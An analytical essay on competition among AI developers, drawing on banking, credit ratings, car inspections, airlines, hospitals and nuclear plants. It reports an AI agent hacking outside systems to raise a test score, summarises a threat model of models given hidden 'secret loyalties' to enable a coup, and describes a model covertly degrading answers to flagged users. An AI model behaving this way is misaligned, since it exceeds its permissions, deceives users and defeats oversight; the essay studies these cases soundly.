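Despite having several rivals close behind, OpenAI paused its own model training in July 2026 after one of its agents broke into other companies' systems while trying to get a better score on a hacking test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to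 develop tools for slowing down together. The statement is useful testimony from insiders, although employees who felt no such pressure had little reason to sign.

Anthropic had temporarily changed its pace by September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but the frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

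In November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

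Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. But the estimate leaves out the purpose of the delay. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the model even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

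As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This should matter more than the pretraining delay, because AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI. Lifland estimates that if this policy stayed in place throughout the takeoff, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland's group built, so it is not an independent check. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

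AI developers can evidently sometimes slow down despite close rivals, but their slowdowns so far have been short. Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, and according to the page's title, OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. It is too early to know whether any rival will slow its own training in response. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

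### An entrant that set an example

Anthropic was a new entrant when it started in 2021. By its own account in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI, the older lab, released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

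In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, a document that lists which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic hoped to start what it calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. OpenAI published a framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and California, New York and the EU have since written such frameworks into law.

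Anthropic says that its safety policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt theirs. The order of events is consistent with this, as is the policies' similar design, in which reaching a capability level triggers a set of safeguards. But others were also encouraging companies to adopt such policies. The non-profit now called METR was promoting the idea to several labs in 2023, and the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit that November. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs that month.

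Anthropic probably supplied the template and may have prompted OpenAI to move faster, but the government deadline seems to better explain why most of the later adopters acted. Internal documents showing when and why OpenAI started drafting its framework would be much better evidence than the dates.

The same kind of evidence suggests that bad examples spread too. Six months after Anthropic broadened its footnote on rivals in October 2024, OpenAI published its own clause. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of frameworks because of the timing should also give it some of the blame for the clauses.

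Anthropic's chief executive no longer thinks that setting a good example is enough. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still describes the race to the top as the company's aim, but argues that developers must also improve capabilities more slowly.

### Safety ratings of new and established developers

The Future of Life Institute's index, whose July 2026 edition failed xAI, allows a rough comparison of new and established developers. The edition of December 2025 scored eight companies on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a D is worth 1:

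| Developer | Founded | Grade, December 2025 | Score | First safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | C+ | 2.67 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | C+ | 2.31 | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | C | 2.08 | May 2024 |
| xAI | 2023 | D | 1.17 | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | D | 1.12 | None by the end of 2025 |
| Meta | 2004 | D | 1.10 | February 2025 |
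| DeepSeek | 2023 | D | 1.02 | None by the end of 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | D− | 0.98 | None by the end of 2025 |

A company's age explains very little of its score. The three companies founded since 2021 average 1.6, compared with 1.5 for the five older ones. With only eight companies, a single one can reverse the comparison. Without Anthropic, the newcomers' average drops to 1.1, but Meta and Alibaba, two of the world's largest technology companies, score no better than that.

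New and old developers scored closer together in another rating. In July 2025 the non-profit SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% for its risk management, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Google DeepMind, which scored well in the index, was only two percentage points ahead of xAI.

xAI's record on its framework is poor. It published a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline for a final version in May, and released its Grok 4 model in July before the framework was finished. But a startup can do better. Magic, a small company that builds AI for programmers, published a framework in July 2024, seven months before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

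The Chinese labs differ from the leading American ones in country as well as age, so their low grades are weak evidence about the effects of new entrants. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul promise but missed the deadline. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all signed a set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024. The index relies on disclosure, so companies may also score lower if their home regulators ask for private filings instead of public reports.

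The newest American labs have hardly any record to judge. The December 2025 index didn't cover Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab or Reflection AI, and Discovery Loop started a month after the July 2026 edition came out. Safe Superintelligence had not released a model by the end of 2025, so its lack of a public framework then is weak evidence of how careful it was. California's SB 53 may not fill the gap, because it requires only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework. Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but outsiders cannot check how his lab tests its models.

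## What happened to safety when other industries opened to new firms

Researchers can study only a handful of AI developers, which have had only a few years to react to newcomers. Other industries have decades of records on thousands of firms. Several of these industries opened abruptly when a government removed a legal barrier, so researchers could compare firms that faced new rivals with similar firms that did not.

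### Banks and the value of a licence

For much of the twentieth century, American law limited competition between banks. It capped the interest they could pay on deposits and generally kept each state's banks out of other states. The federal government also insured deposits, so customers had little reason to ask whether their bank was taking risks. Yet serious trouble began only in the early 1980s, after almost fifty years of deposit insurance. Keeley (1988) tried to explain this delay in *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking*.

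Keeley's explanation rests on charter value, the value of a bank's licence, which comes from the profits the bank can expect to earn while it stays open. Suppose a bank can make safe loans that earn $2 million for certain, or risky loans that have an even chance of earning $8 million or ruining the bank. Deposit insurance repays the customers if the bank fails, so the owners lose only the charter. If the charter is worth $10 million, safe lending leaves the owners with $12 million and the gamble leaves them with $9 million on average. If new rivals reduce the charter's value to $3 million, safe lending leaves the owners with $5 million and the gamble leaves them with $5.5 million on average, so they prefer to gamble.

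Keeley tested this idea on 85 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1970 to 1986. He concluded that competition had eroded charter values and that banks had responded by holding riskier assets and less capital. But interest rates, oil prices and farm incomes also swung sharply in those years, and a bank already in trouble for such reasons would have lost charter value too.

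*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) uses a cleaner test. Between 1982 and 1995, states admitted banks from other states in different years and in a fairly chaotic order. California, for example, let in banks from Arizona in 1987 and from Nevada in 1989. Banks prefer to expand close to home, so the Arizona decision put more pressure on a bank in San Diego than on one in San Francisco. The paper uses such distances to measure the competition facing 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. It compares banks within the same state and year, so a local recession could not distort the result.

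Jiang, Levine and Lin estimated that a bank's share price became 48% more volatile when the competition it faced rose from the 25th percentile to the 75th. Its expected loss on its worst days rose by about as much. Profits and charter values fell, as Keeley's account predicts. Banks also lent more to customers they didn't know and earned more from business outside ordinary lending. The conclusions were the same in the journal version (Jiang, Levine and Lin 2023).

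The effect disappeared when Jiang and colleagues used cruder measures, such as whether a state had opened its borders at all. They take this as a reason to use the finer measure, but a result that depends on the measure deserves some caution. In 1998, Jayaratne and Strahan found that banks had fewer bad loans after states opened up. Competition can also lower interest rates, which makes borrowers less likely to default. Countries with high barriers to new banks have been more likely to suffer banking crises. Competition probably made existing American banks riskier, but it doesn't follow that keeping newcomers out makes a banking system safe.

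New banks are a separate risk. The economist Robert DeYoung followed banks founded in the early 1980s and found that at first they failed less often than established small banks, because they still had most of their founding capital. A few years later they were much more likely to fail, and after that their failure rate approached that of older banks. Banks founded between 2000 and 2008 also failed at more than twice the rate of small established ones, though many of them started just before a financial crisis. Regulators now watch new banks more closely in their first years. A new AI lab that has just raised $1 billion may likewise be most patient at the start and more tempted to cut corners when the money runs low.

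### Checkers paid by the people they check

Investors use credit ratings to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Borrowers pay for their own ratings. Two American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport.

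In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this unevenness to see how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, their ratings were higher by the equivalent of a one-step upgrade for one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time, the figure fell to one in nine and was only weakly significant.

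The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as sound in industries where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. Ordinary accounting ratios predicted default in the high-share industries as well as before, so default had not simply become harder to foresee there.

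Becker and Milbourn's explanation resembles Keeley's. A rating agency builds a reputation for accuracy because it expects to profit from it later, and a new rival reduces that profit. Pleasing the borrower brings in money immediately, while an inflated rating may take ten years to come to light, so any penalty comes much later.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the main finding. They argue that unobserved features of each industry affected both Fitch's growth and the ratings, and they find no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after allowing for this. Evidence on the ratings of governments is also mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after the smaller agency DBRS did.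 Pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings. So a third agency either did real damage or, at best, did not make ratings more accurate.

A different kind of newcomer, the Egan-Jones Rating Company, did improve credit ratings. Investors pay it, rather than borrowers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings before and after Egan-Jones began to cover each firm, and found that S&P's became more responsive to the risk of default. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found Egan-Jones's own ratings less accurate than S&P's and about as good as Fitch's, or better. Egan-Jones seems to have helped by giving investors a second opinion from a firm the borrower hadn't hired, which made flattering ratings easier to spot.

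Car inspections provide far more data. New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to do the testing at a price the state fixes, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year, and the garage may lose thousands of dollars of repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by slightly under a tenth of a percentage point. Since only 7% of cars fail, each extra station let through roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

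Two details suggest that the garages were cheating. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's fleet, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, which a mechanic can more easily pass by erasing the fault codes stored in the car's computer. It was close to zero for newer cars, which face a stricter rule on erased codes.

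Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations led the race to the bottom. Each nearby rival raised a new station's pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, four times the effect on an established station. But with no rivals nearby, a new station's pass rate was almost one point lower than an established station's. On these figures, new stations were more lenient than established ones only where they had five or more rivals nearby. Only about 6% of stations had that many, so new stations were stricter in most places.

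The effect in New York is small, possibly because garages there already had many competitors. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area and about half the areas had just one. When a rival arrived, the chance that a car passed inspection at the existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The increase was largest where the existing firm had been alone, and further rivals added little. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so the existing firm turned away about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in those areas rose by about 20%.

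The government added firms mainly where the number of cars was growing, and that growth might explain part of the extra pollution. It does not explain the higher pass rates, because Barahona and colleagues compared the same cars and the same firms before and after new firms entered. In their model of two rival stations, either both test honestly or both cheat. They doubt that stricter enforcement would help, since enforcement is already intensive and works less well when firms cheat in similar ways. They recommend letting firms compete for the right to be an area's only inspector, or assigning each driver to a station.

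Chile's inspectors also became more lenient about brakes and other safety equipment, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers still learned about the faults and later repaired them or drove more carefully. Drivers have a strong reason to fix bad brakes because they are at risk themselves, whereas most of the exhaust is breathed by other people.

### Airlines and trucking

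The United States ended government control of airline fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety rules. Dozens of airlines entered, fares fell, and the rate of fatal accidents continued its long decline. An early comparison by Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found no significant difference in safety between the newcomers and the established airlines.

A 1990 study by the economist Nancy Rose of 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 found that less profitable airlines went on to have more accidents and minor incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. Competition could therefore make flying more dangerous if it lowers profits. But her study did not separate low profits caused by competition from those with other causes, and bad management may lead to both low profits and accidents.

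In 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared airlines that had been flying for five years or less with older ones. As a group, the new airlines had a higher accident rate between 1990 and 1994. Accidents are so rare that a few can change such averages, but the new airlines also had higher rates of incidents and enforcement action, which are more common.

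ValuJet flight 592 crashed in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet was less than three years old and had grown very fast, partly by hiring other companies to do its maintenance. Workers at one of them, SabreTech, packed old oxygen generators without safety caps and labelled them as empty. The generators started a fire in the cargo hold. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, blamed SabreTech for the packing and ValuJet for failing to supervise it. It also blamed the aviation regulator for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds, a gap that affected established airlines as well. One crash is weak evidence about newcomers in general, but this one shows how a firm can grow faster than its ability to check the work it contracts out.

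After Congress loosened licensing for interstate trucking companies in 1980, the number of carriers rose from about 18,000 to about 40,000 in a decade. Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara found that new carriers had more accidents per mile than established ones. The rate of fatal truck crashes still fell during the 1980s. Congress later put new carriers under closer supervision.

An industry can become safer overall even if its new firms are more dangerous than its established ones. If new trucking companies crash 30% more often per mile and drive 10% of the miles, they raise the industry's crash rate by only 3%, which better brakes and roads can offset in a year or two. This is reassuring for trucking, where the total matters, but less so for an industry in which a single accident could do more harm than all the others combined.

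### Hospitals and nuclear plants

Competition seems to have saved lives in English hospitals. From 2006, patients who needed planned treatment could choose among five hospitals, and a hospital received a fixed price for each patient it treated. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains that local agencies had previously bargained with hospitals over price and volume, and doctors had referred patients to whatever was available. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals that had many alternatives nearby with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. They found that where market concentration was 10% lower, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were about 3% lower, and that hospitals hadn't spent more.

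Heart attack deaths are an odd measure of the effect of patient choice, because an ambulance usually takes patients to a nearby hospital they didn't choose. Critics such as the public health doctor Allyson Pollock asked how choice could have saved these people. The usual reply is that a hospital that improves its management to attract planned patients also treats emergencies better. Other research has found that English hospitals with more rivals were better managed, which supports this reply but doesn't prove it. Heart attack deaths may even be a fairer measure than deaths among planned patients, because hospitals can't attract the healthier cases.

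English hospitals had also competed in the 1990s, but for contracts with local health authorities and at negotiable prices. Burgess, Gossage and Propper found in *Competition and Quality* that more competition was associated with higher death rates after heart attacks. Propper worked on both studies, so differences in the researchers' outlook are unlikely to explain the opposite results.

Price probably explains much of it. Suppose a hospital earns £1,000 on each patient and could spend £50,000 on better nursing. With no rival nearby, better nursing would attract only 30 more patients, worth £30,000, so the hospital doesn't spend the money. With a rival nearby, it would attract 80 more, worth £80,000, so the hospital does. But if hospitals also compete on price and the margin falls to £400, those 80 patients are worth only £32,000, and the spending no longer pays for itself. Health authorities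 in the 1990s could easily compare prices, but death rates were not public for most of the decade.

American nuclear plants are the other encouraging case. When many states opened their electricity markets, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, and some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors with the unsold ones, before and after the sales. She found that the sold reactors became safer and generated more electricity. Her summary for a general audience, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, concludes more cautiously that safety did not worsen and may have improved.

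The new owners had good reason to keep their reactors running. A regulated utility's return depended little on how well its plant performed. An independent producer is paid only for the electricity it sells, so at $40 a megawatt-hour a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 of revenue each day it is idle. Because a fire or an equipment failure can shut a reactor down, safety measures often protect profits too.

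Keeping a reactor running and keeping it safe don't always coincide, because some precautions require a shutdown. In late 2001 the owner of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio persuaded the regulator to let it postpone an inspection by several weeks. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the lid of its vessel. Hausman's measures may miss hazards of this sort, and meltdowns are too rare to use as a measure. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined her results and raised several problems, and Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*.

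In the nuclear case, nobody built a new reactor, and a few experienced companies ended up operating many of the old ones. The case is therefore better evidence about the incentives of a plant's owner than about the effect of new firms entering.

### What separates the good results from the bad

| Industry | What the paying customer mainly wanted | Price | Safety or accuracy after rivalry grew |
|---|---|---|---|
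| Banks | Interest on insured deposits | Increasingly free | Probably worse |
| Credit ratings, new rival paid by borrowers | A high rating | Negotiated | Worse or unchanged |
| Credit ratings, new rival paid by investors | An accurate rating | Negotiated | Better |
| Vehicle inspections | A pass | Fixed or capped | Worse |
| Airlines | A cheap, safe flight | Free | Better overall, with some riskier newcomers |
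| English hospitals, 1990s | A cheap contract | Negotiated | Worse |
| English hospitals, from 2006 | Good treatment | Fixed | Better |
| Nuclear plants | Electricity | Set by the market | Better or unchanged |

When prices are fixed, firms can't undercut one another, so they compete harder on whatever else their customers value. Hospitals improved because patients value good treatment, but garages cheated because drivers want their cars to pass. The effect on safety depends mostly on whether the paying customer wants what society needs. When the customer does, a fixed price helps because it preserves the margin that makes better work worthwhile.

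Customers also have to recognise good work in time to reward it. Becker and Milbourn contrast credit ratings with stock analysts' forecasts, which other researchers have found improve with competition. Investors pay for analysts' forecasts, if indirectly, and find out within months whether they were right. Airline passengers can't judge maintenance, but a crash is public and can ruin the airline. ValuJet did not survive under its own name after flight 592 crashed, but that came too late to protect the people on board.

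Having something to lose makes firms careful, but only if misconduct puts it at risk. New York garages depend on their licences, yet in 2010 the state revoked 66 and suspended 109, affecting fewer than one station in 50. New firms usually have less to lose than established ones. Of the emissions stations that opened during Bennett and colleagues' study, 40% stopped testing within a year and another 34% in their second year, so few could expect to last long enough to benefit from a good reputation.

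These conditions apply differently to each kind of AI startup. A company that builds products is like a hospital when its mistakes hurt the customer, because the customer can notice them, as a law firm will soon notice invented court cases. When the mistakes hurt outsiders, for instance because a tool makes fraud easier, the company is more like the garage, and more rivals could make it less careful.

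The warning from other industries is clearest for startups that test AI models. A developer that chooses and pays its own tester has the same reason to look for a lenient one as a driver with a smoky car has to look for a lenient garage, and each new testing firm gives it another option. Making it easier to start a testing firm would probably improve safety only if somebody else, such as an insurer, a customer or a regulator, chose the tester. Fixing the fee wouldn't be enough, since New York's garages were lenient even when the fee was fixed.

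### Where the comparison with AI is weak

In all of these industries, the harm from a single failure was limited. A plane crash kills the people on board and some on the ground, and a dishonest garage pollutes the air of one city. Bank failures come closest to harming everyone because panic can spread, and Jiang and colleagues found that competition also raised their measures of banks' contribution to system-wide risk. But governments can rescue a banking system, whereas the accidents that race models describe would hurt every rival and bystander, and nobody could make up for them afterwards. Firms in the inspection studies neglected the harm to outsiders even when it was only a small amount of smoke, so those studies may understate the problem for the most dangerous AI systems.

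These industries also had either experienced safety regulators or established tests before they opened. The aviation and nuclear regulators kept their powers when economic controls ended, and the criteria for failing an emissions test were clear. Testers can't yet judge with much confidence whether an AI model is safe, so a frontier lab's customers and regulators know less about its risks than an airline's do. Good results from aviation and nuclear power are therefore weak evidence that an AI industry with few binding rules would handle new firms as well.

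The largest difference from AI is that none of these firms was racing for a prize only the first could win. A hospital that improves its care a year after its neighbour still gains patients, and a third rating agency can do well alongside the other two. The studies measure rivalry over customers, which can lead to lower quality, lower prices or less honest checks. They don't cover firms that hurry because coming second may be worth very little.

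A prize for finishing first changes how having something to lose affects a firm's behavior. In Keeley's account, a bank keeps its charter by surviving, so a valuable future makes it careful. An AI lab in a race may get most of its future value only by winning, so a more valuable future may make it hurry. Gan's race model includes both motives. With three labs and a prize worth three times as much as a surviving lab, the hurdle for a month's delay was 8.3%.

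Suppose price competition halved what a surviving lab is worth without the prize, much as new rivals cut the value of a bank's charter. The prize would then be worth six times as much as a surviving lab, and by Gan's formula the hurdle would rise to about 10.8%, slightly more than if a fourth lab joined the race. Cheap followers that never reach the frontier could therefore make the leaders race harder by cutting their ordinary profits, unless the value of the prize fell by the same proportion.

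## Whether more developers prevent a concentration of power

Race models and the record of other industries deal mainly with accidents and careless work. Many people who favour easier entry worry instead that one company, or the officials who control it, could use a lead in AI to gain power over everyone else.

### From a lead in AI to control of a state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how someone could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and some of them refuse. Such AI could do their jobs instead.

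Davidson estimates that if a company automates its own AI research, there is a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within four months. Labs today are often a few months apart. In that case, a four-month lead would be roughly as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three years apart.

Fewer people would then have access to the best models. The company would withhold some for good reasons, such as keeping hacking tools from criminals, and would no longer need many human researchers. Its chief executive could order the AI systems doing the research to build a "secret loyalty" into the next generation, so that it served the executive's interests while appearing to serve its users. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors. If the army later bought drones or command software built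 on them, the executive could use them against the government. The executive wouldn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

A head of state could concentrate power openly by insisting that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. If nobody had decided what the systems should do when given an illegal order, some might carry it out.

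A company might also gain power without breaking any law. If it produced 5% of a country's output and grew by 50% a year while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, it would produce half of the country's output after about eight years. Davidson and colleagues call this "outgrowing the state", and mention it only as a possibility.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar route, which he calls a tail risk. To encourage growth, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and the companies absorb much of the energy and logistics industries. The companies can then punish a country or a firm by cutting off software it can't do without. Carvalho notes that this risk depends on how cheaply rivals can catch up. He also warns that if AI and robots replace most workers, the rich and powerful will have less reason to pay for schools or keep democratic institutions.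 Having more AI companies would not change that.

### How rivals could interrupt it

A government with several suppliers can refuse one that makes threats. It can also have one developer's systems monitor another's, which would limit the damage from a secret loyalty. But this works only if the suppliers' AI comes from different developers. Davidson and colleagues warn that if several defence contractors all build on one developer's AI, that developer is still a single point of failure.

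Finding a secret loyalty probably takes people who understand the newest training methods, and rival labs also employ such people. But they would need access to the model's training data. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden objective in a model. Teams that could study the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. No lab would willingly show its training data to a competitor, so the experts would probably have to work for an independent auditor or a regulator.

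Staff can refuse an order, report it or resign. Resigning is easier when they can join another lab or start one, as Anthropic's founders did. This check weakens as a lab automates, because a company that needs few researchers loses little when they leave. Davidson and colleagues therefore want employees to keep some influence over development even after AI could replace them.

However, the leader may act against its rivals, so a country with several developers at the start of the dangerous period could have only one by the end. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the leader could outbid its rivals for chips, lobby for restrictions on them in the name of national security, or sabotage their training runs. They also think that company executives or senior officials could still seize power when several companies are about equally capable.

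### One Western project or several

Some people want to merge Western AGI work into a single project like the Manhattan Project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar compare this with leaving the work to several companies.

A single Western project would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. It would also end any competition to look safer, in which companies publish safety research and examine one another's systems. Its effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause before the most dangerous step. But China might pool its own chips, and a project that politicians had justified by the need to beat China might be hard to pause.

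A single project could also be either easier or harder to secure. Defending one project is easier than defending five, and the government would help more. But the project would be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and perhaps start sooner. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect.

The clearest difference between a single project and several competing companies is in how much they concentrate power. A single project would have no competitors to expose its misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best models to outsiders because it would not need the sales to survive. It would also work more closely with the president, who could give each of several companies only limited attention. Lawmakers could limit its power, for instance by requiring it to let many firms adapt and sell its models or by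 barring it from lobbying, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would hold once the project was very powerful.

They conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", but stress how uncertain they are. Their conclusion depends on two judgments. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates, and they expect that regulation could restrain a race between several companies. Someone who disagreed with either could reasonably prefer one project. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* evidently didn't think regulation was restraining the race yet. They also say little about the added risk of an accident with each additional project.

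### An open research commons

Konwinski wants a commons that brings together researchers from many institutions, with enough computing power to work at the frontier, rather than a single project or simply more companies. He compares it to the early internet, which telephone and computer companies had strong incentives to close off. But Vint Cerf's protocols and Tim Berners-Lee's web stayed open, so anyone could build on them without permission.

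The comparison is weaker for AI because training a frontier model costs far more than copying a protocol, which is almost free. Konwinski concedes that a commons would have less money than the largest labs, but he hopes this would push its researchers towards designs, tests and alignment methods that the labs overlook. He also wants it to have access to state-of-the-art models, which for now would have to come largely from the companies it is supposed to counterbalance.

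The commons therefore looks more useful as a source of independent experts than as another supplier. Its researchers could criticise a lab without depending on it for a salary, and a regulator could hire them.

An older argument is that people need access to the models themselves. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that anyone with the full version of a powerful model has far more power than people who can use it only through a restricted service such as a chat window. If only a few licensed companies had full versions, they would have this advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them.

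### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic used this kind of power on a small scale. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, Anthropic had limited the model's help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. When a filter detected such a request, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. Anthropic could weaken the answer by rewriting the request, adjusting the model's internal signals or slightly retraining the model.

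By contrast, when questions about hacking or biology set off a filter, Anthropic openly sent them to a weaker model. It estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than one organisation in 1,000.

The safety reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. The card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), adds that Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. According to the card, enforcing the ban through the model would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". If AI research is about to speed up sharply, as Davidson and colleagues fear, a developer has a reason to keep its best model for research away from careless rivals.

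Critics saw self-interest in Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* and noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Howard pointed out that Anthropic, which he called the top lab, still let itself use its top model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted the visible filters on hacking and biology as consistent but called the hidden limits the damaging part of the story.

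Anthropic apologised the next day. Its explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. An invisible one, it said, can be narrower and released sooner, with few false alarms. Anthropic now called choosing the invisible one "the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would go visibly to the older Opus 4.8, as hacking and biology requests did.

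Anthropic removed the secrecy but kept the limit. Willison would have preferred it to drop this kind of refusal altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to withhold the help, whether competitive or safety-related, and that its mistake was to hide what it was doing. Konwinski objects to more than the secrecy. He thinks Anthropic was wrong to assume that the decision was its own to make.

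Howard's point is the best evidence on motive, because a company worried about AI speeding up AI research would probably restrict its own use as well as its customers'. Anthropic did little to restrict its own use in June, though the 14-day wait it announced in November does restrict it. Anthropic probably had both motives, and the effect on a would-be rival was the same regardless of motive.

Anthropic had disclosed the limits itself, so the episode is better evidence for the value of transparency than for the value of competition. Researchers who objected could also switch to other companies' models, but we can't tell whether the fear of losing customers sped up the reversal.

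### Two opposite calculations

Simple arithmetic shows why people who worry about accidents and people who worry about concentrated power want different numbers of developers. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of a reckless release, meaning that it puts out a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. If the developers behave independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

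with n developers. That is 14% for three and 40% for ten.

Now suppose that a would-be ruler has an independent 10% chance of capturing each developer, and must capture all of them to abuse their power. With n developers, the chance of success is 0.1ⁿ, which is 10% with one developer and 0.1% with three. Going from one developer to three adds about nine percentage points to the risk of a reckless release and removes about ten from the risk of abuse. Going from three to ten adds another 26 points to the risk of a reckless release but lowers the risk of abuse by at most 0.1 points.

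The calculation about power uses invented numbers and also assumes that a would-be ruler must capture every developer. If capturing one were enough, three developers would raise the risk from 10% to 27% and ten would raise it to 65%. If a would-be ruler needed any two of three, the risk would be 2.8%. Davidson and colleagues' account of a few battalions suggests that control of part of a country's military AI could be enough. Extra developers protect a state only if the uncaptured ones can notice what is happening and stop it.

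### What developers have in common

Both calculations also assume independence, which is doubtful. Most developers depend on the same few suppliers of chips and computing power, and Google and its parent company have also invested in several of the labs. Anyone who controlled one of these suppliers could put pressure on several developers at once.

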